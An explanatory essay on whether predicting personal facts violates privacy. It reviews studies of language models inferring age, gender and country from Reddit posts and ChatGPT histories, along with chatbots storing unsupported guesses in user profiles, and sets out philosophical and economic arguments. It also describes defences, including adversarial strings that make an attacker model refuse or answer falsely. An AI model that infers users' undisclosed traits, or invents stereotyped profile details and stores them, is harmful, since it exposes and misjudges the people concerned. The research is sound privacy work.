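Robin Staab and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 520 real Reddit profiles, which they had labelled by hand for eight personal attributes. Tsaprazlis and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models could infer personal information without having memorised text about the person. Staab's team did not release the profiles because they were too sensitive, but published a set of synthetic comments. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o inferred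 71% of attributes correctly from these comments, against 54% to 56% for two older Llama models from Meta. Synthetic comments may contain clearer clues than real ones, so these percentages may not hold for ordinary posts.

Much simpler tools can also detect signs of personal traits in text. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained basic classifiers on more than a million Reddit comments by people who had stated their traits elsewhere on the site. Gender, being from the United States and being under 25 were easier to predict than personality type. The size of the effect is uncertain because they reported only the combinations of trait and forum that had looked promising in earlier trials. Some comments also disclosed the trait directly, with phrases such as "I'm a single male".

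### ChatGPT histories without the self-descriptions

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed such phrases before testing what a model could infer. They paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and matched these with survey answers on age, gender and country. Dropping the shortest histories left 1,057 people.

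The researchers used the language model Llama-3.3-70B as both filter and attacker. As the filter, it removed every message in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. As the attacker, it read the remaining messages, wrote a short explanation and predicted the user's age bracket, gender and country. The researchers gave it no examples of users with known traits, so its predictions relied on patterns from its original training.

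Zaman and Garimella scored the results with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of people given a label who really belong to that group, and recall is the share of the group who receive the label. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

so a model scores well only if both are high. For women, precision was 0.76 and recall 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. The overall figures in the next table average the F1 of each group, weighted by its size. The last column is calculated from the published recall figures.

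| Trait | F1, always giving the commonest answer | F1, conventional classifier | F1, language model | People the language model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 76% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 52% |

The country result is the most striking, because the model could have named any country. However, some clues were obvious, such as Brazilians often writing in Portuguese. The paper's introduction describes also removing names of places and organisations, but its methods section describes this step only as part of a separate count of what people disclosed, so local place names may have stayed in the text the model read. For age, the language model was only slightly more accurate than the conventional classifier.

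When the model settled on the correct gender or country for a user, it needed a median of only the first 5% of their messages, the smallest portion tested. For age, the median was 70%.

The averages conceal very uneven results:

| Group | People | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
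| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 0% |

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. To find out why, Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of its explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model took technical topics as a sign that a user was male, technical skill as a sign that they were Western, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and contemporary interests as a sign that they were young. For example, it placed users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger age brackets. A language model's explanations do not always reflect what produced its answer, but the errors fit the same pattern. When the model named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom in 113 of 124 cases. Its precision for India also implies that it labelled about 60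 people from the other three countries as Indian.

Zaman and Garimella conclude that the method harms people because it exposes those who fit the patterns the model learned and misrepresents those who do not. Their volunteers, recruited from a crowdworking site, were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than their countries' populations. The study did not examine how advertisers or employers might use the predictions.

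For 212 of the Indian volunteers, the researchers compared ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube records. YouTube searches gave the best result for religion (F1 of 0.83) and ChatGPT histories for education (0.78). No source scored above 0.62 for income or 0.52 for voting preference. Google searches scored 0.90 for gender, but 174 of the 212 volunteers were men, so answering "male" every time would have scored about 0.74.

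### Why accuracy differs between traits and between people

A trait is easy to predict when it affects much of what people do and leaves traces in the available data. A person's country shapes their language, currency and shopping, whereas a parental separation years earlier leaves only faint traces in their Facebook likes. Traits that change are also harder to predict. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that this is why relationship status was difficult to predict, and why likes accumulated over years poorly predicted satisfaction with life, which varies with mood.

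Errors in the answers treated as correct also limit measured accuracy. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that language models could hardly tell whether two podcast speakers belonged to the same age group. But the age labels came from software that analyzed the speakers' voices, and human listeners agreed with those labels only 64% of the time.

The small number of people over 45 in Zaman and Garimella's study cannot explain why Llama missed them all. Small groups often get worse results because a model has few examples of them to learn from, but Llama was not trained on any of the volunteers. The differences between groups more likely come from the text it was trained on, in which older people and women may rarely appear as the writers of technical questions.

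A model can also be wrong about everyone in a smaller group because it minimizes its mistakes overall. Suppose 80% of the people who ask a chatbot about Linux, a computer operating system, are men, and the model has no other information about them. It will make the fewest mistakes by always answering "male", which is right for 80% of these people and wrong for every woman. The same women are misclassified each time they ask, so the mistakes do not average out.

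### Profiles with little evidence behind them

Zaman and Garimella asked their model to guess, but chatbots that remember their users also guess about them when asked for something else, such as a gift idea. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Personalization Mirage*. They gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set the models six tasks, including choosing a birthday present, writing a dating profile and describing the user's apartment. Another language model then judged whether the three facts supported each of 143,616 claims about the users. A human checker agreed with its judgments on 95% of a sample of 400.

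Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims lacked adequate support. The rate also varied by task, from 27% for gifts to 59% for apartments. It was higher for invented users who fitted a stereotype (45%) than for those who defied one (37%), which suggests that models fill in more details when a user fits a familiar type. These figures are not error rates, because Sun and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported even if it happened to match the invented user's full profile. Some unsupported claims were also unavoidable, since describing a stranger's apartment requires making up details.

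An unsupported guess can do more harm if the system saves it as a fact. In a trial with two invented users and eight rounds of conversation, nine of the 12 models steadily added inferred traits to their stored profiles, and those that added the most rarely removed any. However, the trial's instructions told the models to keep earlier entries. Asking a model to check its own work does not reliably solve the problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the independent judge flagged 49%.

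### Do better models stop misjudging people?

Zaman and Garimella tested four models on samples of 100 users. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 68% to 83% for country, 62% to 76% for gender and 38% to 51% for age. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, is well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models could probably infer more and should avoid some of the errors these four made, particularly those that come from crude stereotypes.

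Other errors will remain as long as the model has the same information. In the shopper example, a model that sees only the purchase pattern cannot tell ill shoppers from healthy ones with the same pattern, however advanced it is.

Larger models are not always more careful, either. In Sun and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano. Even the two best performers, from Google and Anthropic, made unsupported claims 35% of the time.

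Operators could avoid many misjudgments without improving the model if they allowed it to give no answer. Zaman and Garimella's instructions required a prediction for every user and offered no "unknown" option, so the model had to choose a gender even for someone who had only asked about software. Mühlhoff proposed the answer "not predictable" for such cases. Withholding weak predictions reduces misjudgments, but people whose traits the model can predict with confidence remain exposed.

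### Rewriting text to defeat inference

People can try to protect themselves by changing their text before a model reads it, but removing obvious identifiers helps only a little. On Staab's synthetic comments, GPT-4 inferred 56% of attributes after a Microsoft tool had masked the identifying words, compared with 71% for GPT-4o on the originals.

Yan and colleagues developed a more thorough method called TRACE. One language model finds the words that contribute most to a guess, and another explains step by step how an attacker would reach it. The second model then rewrites the revealing passages, and the process repeats. GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing fell from 71% to between 27% and 28%. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, a language model rated the result 87% for preserving meaning and readability.

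The protection varied by trait. In tests with Llama-2-13B, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 79% to 53% for gender and from 51% to 41% for income. A rewriter can remove or blur a place name. Gender has only two values in the data, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and 53% accuracy may mean that the text reveals very little about gender.

Another of their methods leaves the post as it is and adds a short string of text, found by automated trial and error, that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. Used alone, this method cut accuracy to below 7% on four open models. Finding the string requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so Yan and colleagues could not apply the method to GPT-4o or Google's Gemini. An attacker who noticed the string could also delete it.

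For models that answered despite the added string, Yan and colleagues designed another string that steers the model towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. It reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 58% to 10%. This protects the writer's privacy, but it could be harmful if somebody acts on the false answer.

Sharing less text also helps. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues limited the released transcript to about 50 words, the strongest models lost the most accuracy in matching speakers, even when they had plenty of other speech to compare it with. All of these defences work only on a person's own writing or speech, so they don't affect predictions from purchases or from contact lists that other people upload.

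## Does predicting a fact about someone violate their privacy?

In April 2021 the US Census Bureau published trial data from the differential privacy system it planned to use for the 2020 census, and gave the public a month to comment. Kenny and colleagues responded with a working paper on how the system would affect redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries. Among other things, they tested whether someone could still guess a named voter's ethnicity from the protected figures.

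They used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates ethnicity from a surname and an address. For each ethnic group, BISG multiplies two numbers:

Pr(surname | group) × Pr(group | census block)

One way to estimate a person's race from their surname and address is to multiply two numbers for each racial group. The first is how common the surname is within the group, and the second is the group's share of the person's census block, a small area of a few streets. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probability that the person belongs to that group. Suppose 0.4% of Black Americans and 0.1% of white Americans have a certain surname, and someone with that name lives on a block that is 30% Black and 70% white. The products are 0.12% and 0.07%, so the person has a 63% chance of being Black. If the same person moves to a block that is 5% Black and 95% white,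 the estimate falls to 17%.

Kenny and colleagues applied three versions of BISG to about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. One version used 2010 census data protected by an older method, and the other two used the same data after the Census Bureau had added differential privacy. All three appeared equally accurate. The researchers concluded that the new system's data "may not provide universal privacy protection".

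### The case for "no"

Ten specialists in privacy and cryptography disagreed. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the result showed differential privacy doing its job, because it is meant to preserve patterns while hiding individual records. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Publishing data violates someone's privacy only if it reveals something that depends on that person's own record.
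2. The relationship between surnames, places and ethnicity would be the same without any one person's record.
3. Applying that relationship to a voter requires only the voter's name and address, which the user already has.
4. So neither learning the relationship nor applying it violates the voter's privacy.

They illustrate this with a 40-year-old smoker, Mr S. Anyone who knows he smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer, but researchers established the link before he was born. They write that calling this conclusion a violation of his privacy would "define science to be a privacy attack".

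The example convincingly shows that the researchers who studied smoking did not wrong Mr S. By the same reasoning, the Census Bureau does not wrong a voter by publishing accurate figures for a block. But someone who uses the research may still wrong Mr S, as when an employer hears that he smokes and refuses to hire him because of the likely medical costs.

Bun and colleagues also argue that a BISG estimate is not about the individual, because it changes when the person moves house. This argument is less persuasive, because a doctor's estimate of a patient's heart attack risk changes with the patient's blood pressure and is still about that patient.

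Mr S is also an unusually easy case because everybody knows that smoking causes cancer, so he can foresee what people will conclude when he lights a cigarette. Target's customers had no reason to expect that buying unscented lotion would suggest they were pregnant.

### Mühlhoff's predictive privacy

Mühlhoff used almost the same example in a 2023 article. Concluding that a particular smoker, Alice, is more likely to develop cancer crosses his "prediction gap" between a population and an individual, a step that Bun and colleagues treat as an ordinary use of science. His case for calling it a privacy problem has four steps:

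1. People have good reason to object when others act on sensitive facts that they have chosen not to disclose.
2. A prediction allows others to act as though the person had disclosed the fact.
3. This is true even if the training data were anonymous, and even if the prediction is wrong.
4. So predicting such a fact without the person's knowledge, or against their will, can violate their privacy.

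Mühlhoff has defined the violation in different ways:

| | 2021 definition | 2023 definition for individuals and groups | 2023 definition for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone predicts | Sensitive information | Personal information | Whatever large data processors are able to predict |
| Basis of the prediction | Data about many other people | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attitude of the target | Unaware or unwilling | Unaware or unwilling | Not relevant |
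| What must follow | Decisions that affect somebody's well-being or freedom | Unequal treatment must be possible | Nothing, because the power to predict is enough |

Mühlhoff's 2021 definition of a privacy violation requires that a prediction lead to a decision with real effects. He presented this requirement as a practical choice and left open whether a prediction that nobody acts on is also a violation. In his 2023 version, the possibility of unequal treatment is enough. He wants the law to intervene before harm occurs, partly because individuals struggle to notice and prove that a prediction has harmed them.

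The change makes the definition very broad, since almost any prediction about a person could lead somebody to treat them differently. A neighbour who guesses that a couple are about to divorce might stop inviting them to dinner. The definition for society avoids this by focusing on large data processors. Mühlhoff accepts that bank advisers and doctors judged people by stereotypes long before machine learning, but says the new danger is scale, because a company can apply one model to millions of people at almost no extra cost. However, a rule against concentrated predictive power does not explain what is wrong with a single prediction about Alice.

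Mühlhoff argues in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination* that differential privacy helps companies build this predictive power. He says the same of federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place. Both methods let a company advertise strong privacy protection while training models that sort people by health, wealth or ethnicity. The promise of protection also makes users more willing to hand over the sensitive data these models need. Mühlhoff calls predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists" and suspects that industry promotes differential privacy to keep discriminatory business models viable.

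Mühlhoff offers no evidence about the companies' motives. His point about reassurance is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing how much people share with and without a promise of anonymity. "Antagonists" seems too strong, because his own 2023 comparison of threats lists differential privacy as a defence against re-identification and predictive privacy as a defence against prediction. A regulator could require both by making a company protect its contributors' records and limiting whom it may apply the model to.

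### Contextual integrity and the shop that tells an insurer

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, people expect information to move in ways that suit the setting it came from, and moving it in other ways is a violation. She rejects the idea that information is either private or free for anyone to use. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, summarise the features that matter: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the terms on which the sender passes it on (the "transmission principle").

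The table applies these five parameters to a shop that infers a customer's illness from her purchases and sells the result to an insurer. It also includes two ordinary exchanges for comparison.

| Parameter | Customer buys remedies | Customer applies for insurance | Shop tells insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Sender | Customer | Customer | Shop |
| Recipient | Shop | Insurer | Insurer |
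| Type of information | Purchases | State of health | Probable illness |
| Transmission principle | To complete a sale | In answer to a question on a form | For payment, without her knowledge |

The insurer may receive health information in both the second and third cases, but the sender and the terms differ, and that is enough to make the third a violation.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply before the shop tells anyone it has inferred that the customer is ill. She appropriately gave the shop a record of her purchases, but she never told it about an illness and may not know she has one. If the theory covers only information that passes from one party to another, the shop has done nothing wrong by making the inference, or even by using it to choose which offers she sees.

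One reply is that the shop broke the terms on which it received her purchase data, since she gave it to complete a sale, not to have her health assessed. This reply works only if there is a recognised norm about what shops may infer from sales records. Many customers have never thought about the question, and if shops made such inferences routinely, people might come to expect them. A theory based on existing norms would then have less reason to object.

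Nissenbaum wrote about big data and consent with Solon Barocas in 2014. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, cites them for the point that clearly personal information can often be inferred from information that is clearly not personal. He also groups them with writers who think an inference can infringe someone's privacy if the person did not intend to disclose the inferred fact. On that reading, the shop's inference is a problem even if the shop never tells the insurer.

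### What ChatGPT users accept

Contextual integrity depends on what people regard as appropriate, so evidence about their reactions is relevant. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and built a tool that picked out facts from their exported chat histories, then used a language model to draw further conclusions from those facts. For example, a request for help with a sick-leave email might lead to a conclusion about the writer's health or relationship with their manager. The tool showed which messages each conclusion was based on and scored how sensitive the conclusion was, using questions based on contextual integrity.

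The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Each participant chose one that stood out in each category, and the tool added the most sensitive one they had not chosen. This gave 215 inferences in total, 12 for each participant except one, who had 11. Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy, intrusiveness and comfort, and said how comfortable they would be with three uses of it.

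| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves its conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose which ads to show | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants were fairly relaxed about the inferences themselves, with an average comfort rating of 3.97, and reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 2 or lower. Some of these inferences were wrong, such as one that treated a detail from a job advertisement a participant had pasted in as a fact about them. Others were accurate, including one about legal records related to gender identity that left a participant feeling violated. Overall, 22 uncomfortable inferences were inaccurate and 15 were accurate.

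Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. The 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but not surprising. This supports the distinction between Mr S, who can foresee what people will conclude from his smoking, and the Target customer, who cannot foresee what the retailer will conclude from her lotion purchases.

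The gap between the platform and advertisers fits contextual integrity well, because the inference was the same and only its recipient and use changed. The study cannot separate the effects of those two changes, since each question paired one recipient with one use. The sample was also small, young and very familiar with AI, and its members had agreed to let a research tool analyse their chats, so other people might be less comfortable. But the tool selected half of the inferences for their sensitivity, and an ordinary set might have caused less discomfort. People may also permit a use without being comfortable with it. One participant described accepting the platform's use as a violation they had "consented and signed away" in return for help with writing emails.

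### Can a person keep a right over what others infer?

In 2014 the Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Samaritans Radar. It scanned the public tweets of people a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people whose tweets it scanned. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Many Twitter users disagreed, and the charity withdrew the app nine days after launching it.

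The charity's defence resembles a view that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson set out in 1975. Thomson held that people who let others see something waive their right to privacy over it, even if they do so by accident. Rumbold and Wilson extend this view to inferences, so that someone who publishes a fact also waives any right over what others can work out from it. They then argue against it:

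1. People have a right to a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others.
2. They can waive this right only intentionally.
3. Somebody who publishes one fact may have no idea that it reveals another.
4. So they keep their right over the second fact if they would have wanted it to stay private.

In Rumbold and Wilson's main example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to encourage donations to medical research. She does not realise that specialists can tell from it that she has a rare genetic disorder, which she has kept secret. A researcher, Brian, works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson say that Brian violates her right to privacy, although she published the data herself. Brian could publish her eye colour without wronging her, because he has no reason to think she wants to hide it. They make the same distinction for Twitter, where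 predicting flu from tweets about cold symptoms is acceptable but detecting suicidal thoughts is not.

On Rumbold and Wilson's view, if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced her condition from her stories, he would infringe her right to privacy merely by making the effort. They accept this awkward consequence with two qualifications. People have no duty to avoid conclusions they cannot help drawing, such as realising from one taste of a friend's cooking that he did not spend the summer training as a chef. An infringement can also be justified overall, as when someone tells a woman's family that she has lost her job so that they can help her. Rumbold and Wilson leave aside analyses of large anonymous data sets in which nobody tries to identify individuals, so their argument applies to predicting facts about a particular person but not to training the model.

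Mainz defends the opposite view, which he calls the Inference Principle. It holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows that people need dialysis because their kidneys have failed, but Smith does not. Mainz thinks it is hard to see how Tom could wrong Smith by inferring that his kidneys have failed. He applies the same reasoning to a data scientist who uses a model to predict that his neighbour votes Republican, based on what the neighbour has told him about his pickup truck.

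The principle covers only making an inference, not publishing or acting on it, so it does not excuse Brian for going to the newspapers. Mainz suggests that if Tom had asked about the dialysis to find out something Smith wanted to hide, he might have obtained the facts by deception, in which case the principle would not apply. A shop that set up a loyalty scheme to predict illness, but told customers only about the discounts, would be in much the same position. Mainz also concedes that companies and governments may have obtained much of their personal data illegitimately.

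His other argument is that merely having a thought cannot violate anybody's rights. *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* argues similarly that acquiring information is something that happens to a person, not something they do, so people can have rights only against particular ways of getting information and particular uses of it. This reasoning defends Sherlock Holmes better than it defends the shop. Holmes may be unable to stop himself from thinking, but collecting purchase data, training a model and running it on customers are all things a company chooses to do.

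### Whether a probability is enough

The philosopher Lauritz Munch raises a different doubt about whether predictions violate privacy. A statistical inference has the form "most Fs are Gs; this person is an F; so this person is probably a G". Such evidence may justify only a degree of confidence, whereas seeing something or hearing it from a witness can justify outright belief. If people lose privacy only when someone else comes to know a fact about them, a prediction might never reduce their privacy.

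Munch (2021) argues in *Don't Look* that the answer should depend on why privacy matters. If the reasons for protecting it also apply when someone learns only that a fact is very probable, then statistical inferences can violate privacy. One such reason is the risk that people will misuse what they find out. For example, an insurer can profit from raising a customer's premium if she is very likely to be ill, even if it isn't certain that she is.

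Munch compares predicting what is in someone's safe with using an X-ray device to look inside it. Most people would object to the device even though its images can be blurred or misleading. Munch therefore sees no necessary moral difference between predicting and looking when they provide about equally strong evidence. Many predictions in use don't meet this condition. The 55% estimate for the new shopper is much weaker evidence than a slightly blurred picture, although an insurer could still act on it.

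### Four cases

The table shows where the positions disagree about whether a prediction violates privacy, by applying each position to four cases. In the first, a patient asks a doctor what is wrong, and the doctor makes a diagnosis using patterns in other patients' records. In the second, someone guesses from a friend's new clothes and good mood that the friend has a new partner, and keeps quiet. In the third, a shop wrongly predicts that a healthy customer is ill, and her insurer charges her more. In the fourth, the shop correctly predicts an illness, but nobody sees or uses the result.

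| Position | Doctor's diagnosis | Friend's guess | False prediction | True but unused prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Mühlhoff, 2021 definition | No | No | Yes | No, though he leaves room for a wider definition |
| Mühlhoff, 2023 definition for individuals | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes, if it could lead to unequal treatment |
| Contextual integrity | No | No | Yes, when it reaches the insurer | Unclear |
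| Rumbold and Wilson | No | Only if the friend was hiding it and the guesser tried to find out | Unclear | Yes, if the shop had reason to think she wanted it private |
| Mainz | No | No | Doubtful | No, if the shop obtained her purchases legitimately |
| Munch | No | Possibly | Left open | Possibly |

Everyone can accept the doctor's diagnosis, because the patient asked for it. The doctor relies on other people's records, as the shop does, so an inference doesn't violate privacy just because it uses strangers' data. People would disagree again if the doctor also ran a model to look for an inherited disease that the patient had said she did not want to know about.

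The friend's guess is a difficult case for the broader definitions, because people make guesses like this all the time and a moral rule that condemned most of them would be hard to take seriously. Rumbold and Wilson reduce this problem by excusing conclusions people cannot help drawing, but they still count a deliberate attempt to work out a friend's secret as an infringement.

A healthy customer whom a model wrongly predicts to be ill can fairly complain about her premium, but it is less clear that she can complain about privacy, since nobody has learned anything true about her health. Munch gives the example of a gay man who the evidence strongly suggests is not gay. It is unclear whether he has lost any privacy, since the evidence misleads anyone who relies on it. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone could violate their right to privacy.

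A further proposal by Munch avoids this difficulty by holding that privacy rights protect people against certain kinds of inquiry, whether or not the inquirer learns anything. Munch's example is PRISM, a US National Security Agency programme that mostly collected people's data without examining it. PRISM may have violated their rights even though the agency learned no particular facts about most of them. On this view, the shop would wrong healthy and ill customers alike by trying to discover whether they are ill. The healthy customer's higher premium would be a separate injury caused by a mistake.

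The same account explains why a prediction might matter even if the shop never uses it. The shop has still made the inquiry, and the result sits in a database that an employee could read or someone could buy. *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* supports the opposite conclusion, because the shop hasn't used the information and may have done nothing wrong in obtaining it. The case for calling an unused prediction a violation is strongest when the shop had good reason to think the customer wanted to keep the fact to herself and sought it anyway.

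### Is the wrong unfairness instead?

Cynthia Dwork was one of the ten signatories of the 2021 statement. In *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*, she and the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan had also argued that privacy is often the wrong complaint. They were writing about online advertising, where companies sort people into categories and show them different offers. They argue that people suffer the resulting disadvantage whether or not they agreed to the use of their data. Computer scientists have treated advertising systems that avoid learning the identity of the person they target as a solution to the privacy problem, but that person still gets the worse offer.

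Privacy rules that keep data on sex or ethnicity out of a system can make unfairness harder to find, because an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group to check whether the system treats women or ethnic minorities worse. A voter might resent BISG's estimate of their race as an intrusion, but the same estimate could help an auditor find out whether a company gives worse terms to people who are probably Black.

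Dwork and Mulligan would rather regulate how systems classify people. In one of their proposals, people outside a company, such as policymakers, define who counts as similar for a given purpose, and auditors use test cases to check that the company's system treats similar people alike. They also mention requiring companies to make a standard offer and to disclose the categories they use.

Fairness explains the harm of a false prediction better than the privacy theories do. A healthy customer who pays more than other healthy customers because she was predicted to be ill can clearly complain of unfairness, whatever anyone learned about her. But fairness does not cover every objection. A retailer with a perfectly accurate pattern could identify all 20,000 ill shoppers and send each of them the same helpful leaflet. It would have treated similar people alike, but a shopper whose family opened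 the envelope could still object that it had exposed her illness.

In *Analogous Wrongs*, Schneider (2024) suggests that direct discrimination and privacy violations have a similar structure. Direct discrimination means disadvantaging someone for a reason that ought not to count, such as their race or gender. Schneider proposes that violating someone's privacy likewise means believing something about them for a reason that ought not to count. If so, a shop manager who concludes from a customer's basket that she is ill could wrong her by relying on that evidence, even if the manager treats her like everyone else.

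## Does withholding one's own data help, and can a group be harmed as a group?

A shopper who does not want a retailer to predict her illness can withhold her data in two ways. As a target, she can hide the facts the model needs by paying cash and carrying no loyalty card. The retailer then has no basket to examine, and its estimate stays at 2%. As a possible contributor, she can keep her medical and shopping history out of the training data, but this achieves almost nothing because the 55% estimate comes from other people's records.

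Withholding the basket works, but few people can withhold all such data. Ordinary activities such as travelling, installing a smart electricity meter or applying for a flat leave records that a model could use.

### Reachable without a name

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, argue that anonymity and consent could not protect people from such predictions even if both worked perfectly. In their account, people want anonymity so that others cannot phone them, turn up at their door, punish them or hold them to account. They call exposure to these actions "reachability", and removing a person's name does not end it.

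An advertising company may hold no names. It gives each browser a code, records the browser's activity under that code, and recognises the browser when it returns. The company may call the code an "anonymous identifier", but it is a pseudonym. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, accept that such a code makes it harder for a stranger to turn up at someone's door with a folder of embarrassing facts. But the code does not change which offers and information the company shows the person using the browser.

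Stricter anonymisation would address part of this complaint, since the industry uses the term much more loosely than computer scientists do. But it would not prevent inference, because inference does not depend on names.

### The tyranny of the minority

Consent fails for a related reason. When a few people volunteer a fact about themselves, a company can infer the same fact about others who share their more visible traits. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is Target's pregnancy score, which relied on the few customers who had joined the baby-shower registry.

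Barocas and Nissenbaum cite Alan Mislove and colleagues, who found in 2010 that a social network could infer several traits across its membership if as few as 20% of users disclosed them. In the shopper example the share could be far smaller, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many people consent, not on their share of the population. The table shows how far chance would typically move the 55% estimate if only some of the million shoppers agreed to contribute.

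| Shoppers who consent | Of these, shoppers with the purchase pattern | Typical sampling error in the 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 21,800 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 2,180 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 218 | 3.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | about 22 | 11 percentage points |

If 99% of shoppers refused to share their data, the retailer's estimate would still usually be within a few points of 55%. The retailer would therefore have little reason to spend money persuading them to consent.

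These figures are based on the assumption that the people who consent resemble those who refuse. Women who join a baby registry may plan further ahead and shop differently than other pregnant women. If one kind of person consistently refuses, a model trained without their data will predict less accurately for them, so they will be less exposed but more often misjudged.

The consenting minority may not know what they have agreed to, either. Barocas and Nissenbaum give the example of an electricity company with smart meters. The company can easily explain that it will record each household's usage and advise customers on saving energy. But it cannot ask them to agree to uses it has not yet thought of, and it might later work out how many people live in a home, when they go to bed and when they are on holiday, or combine the readings with data from other companies.

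### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

When a transaction harms an outsider, economists call the harm an externality. In *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022), the outsider is anyone whose traits resemble those of the person sharing data. The paper models a platform that offers people money or a service in exchange for their data. The more accurately the platform can estimate a person's trait, the more it earns and the more privacy that person loses.

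Suppose two sisters, Carla and Dina, each have a health score with variance 1, and the correlation between their scores is 0.8. Each sister's data reveals her score plus random noise, also with variance 1. We measure the platform's knowledge of a score by the share of its variance that the platform can explain, from 0% (it knows only the average) to 100% (it knows the score exactly).

If only Dina shares, the platform explains 1/(1 + 1) = 50% of the variance in her score. If only Carla shares, it still explains 0.8²/(1 + 1) = 32% of the variance in Dina's. If I is the share that other people's data already explains, Dina's own data adds

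(1 − I)² / (2 − I)

which is 0.68²/1.68, or about 28 percentage points. With both sisters' data, the platform explains about 60%. Before Carla shared, Dina could keep 50 points of information from the platform by refusing. Now her refusal keeps back only 28.

The same formula shows what happens when more people share. The next table assumes that every pair of people has the same correlation.

| Other people who share | Already explained, correlation 0.8 | Hidden by refusing, correlation 0.8 | Already explained, correlation 0.3 | Hidden by refusing, correlation 0.3 |
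|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 points | 0% | 50 points |
| 1 | 32% | 28 points | 5% | 47 points |
| 10 | 70% | 7 points | 19% | 36 points |
| 100 | 79% | 4 points | 28% | 30 points |

Withholding one's own data therefore does almost nothing to hide a trait that closely resembles other people's, but it still hides a good deal when the resemblance is weak.

A platform only has to pay Dina for the privacy she loses by sharing, so Carla's decision to share also lowers Dina's price. Suppose that explaining all the variance in one sister's score would be worth $100 to the platform and would cost that sister $150 in lost privacy. If Dina were the only one sharing, she would want 50% of $150, or $75. Once Carla has shared, Dina will accept about $41. The same is true of Carla once Dina has shared, so the platform can buy both sisters' data for about $83. The information is worth $119 to the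 platform, for a profit of about $36.

Each sister loses $89 worth of privacy and receives $41, which leaves her $48 worse off. Dina would do no better by refusing to sell, because Carla's data alone would cost her 32% of $150, which is also $48. Together the sisters lose $96, while the platform gains $36. Both sell willingly, although each values her privacy more than the platform values the information.

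A low price for personal data may only mean that other people have already revealed most of what the seller could hide. This weakens the common argument that people care little about privacy because they give their data away so cheaply. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that other people's disclosures can lower the price in a theoretical model where people know how closely their traits match. They do not measure how much this effect lowers real prices.

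If neither sister sold her data, neither would lose anything. If the platform offers each of them $41, both refusing is also a stable outcome, since neither would accept that price to share alone. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the platform can steer people to the outcome it prefers. Even if the sisters agreed to refuse, the platform could offer Carla slightly more than $75 to break the agreement, then pay Dina $41 and still make about $3.

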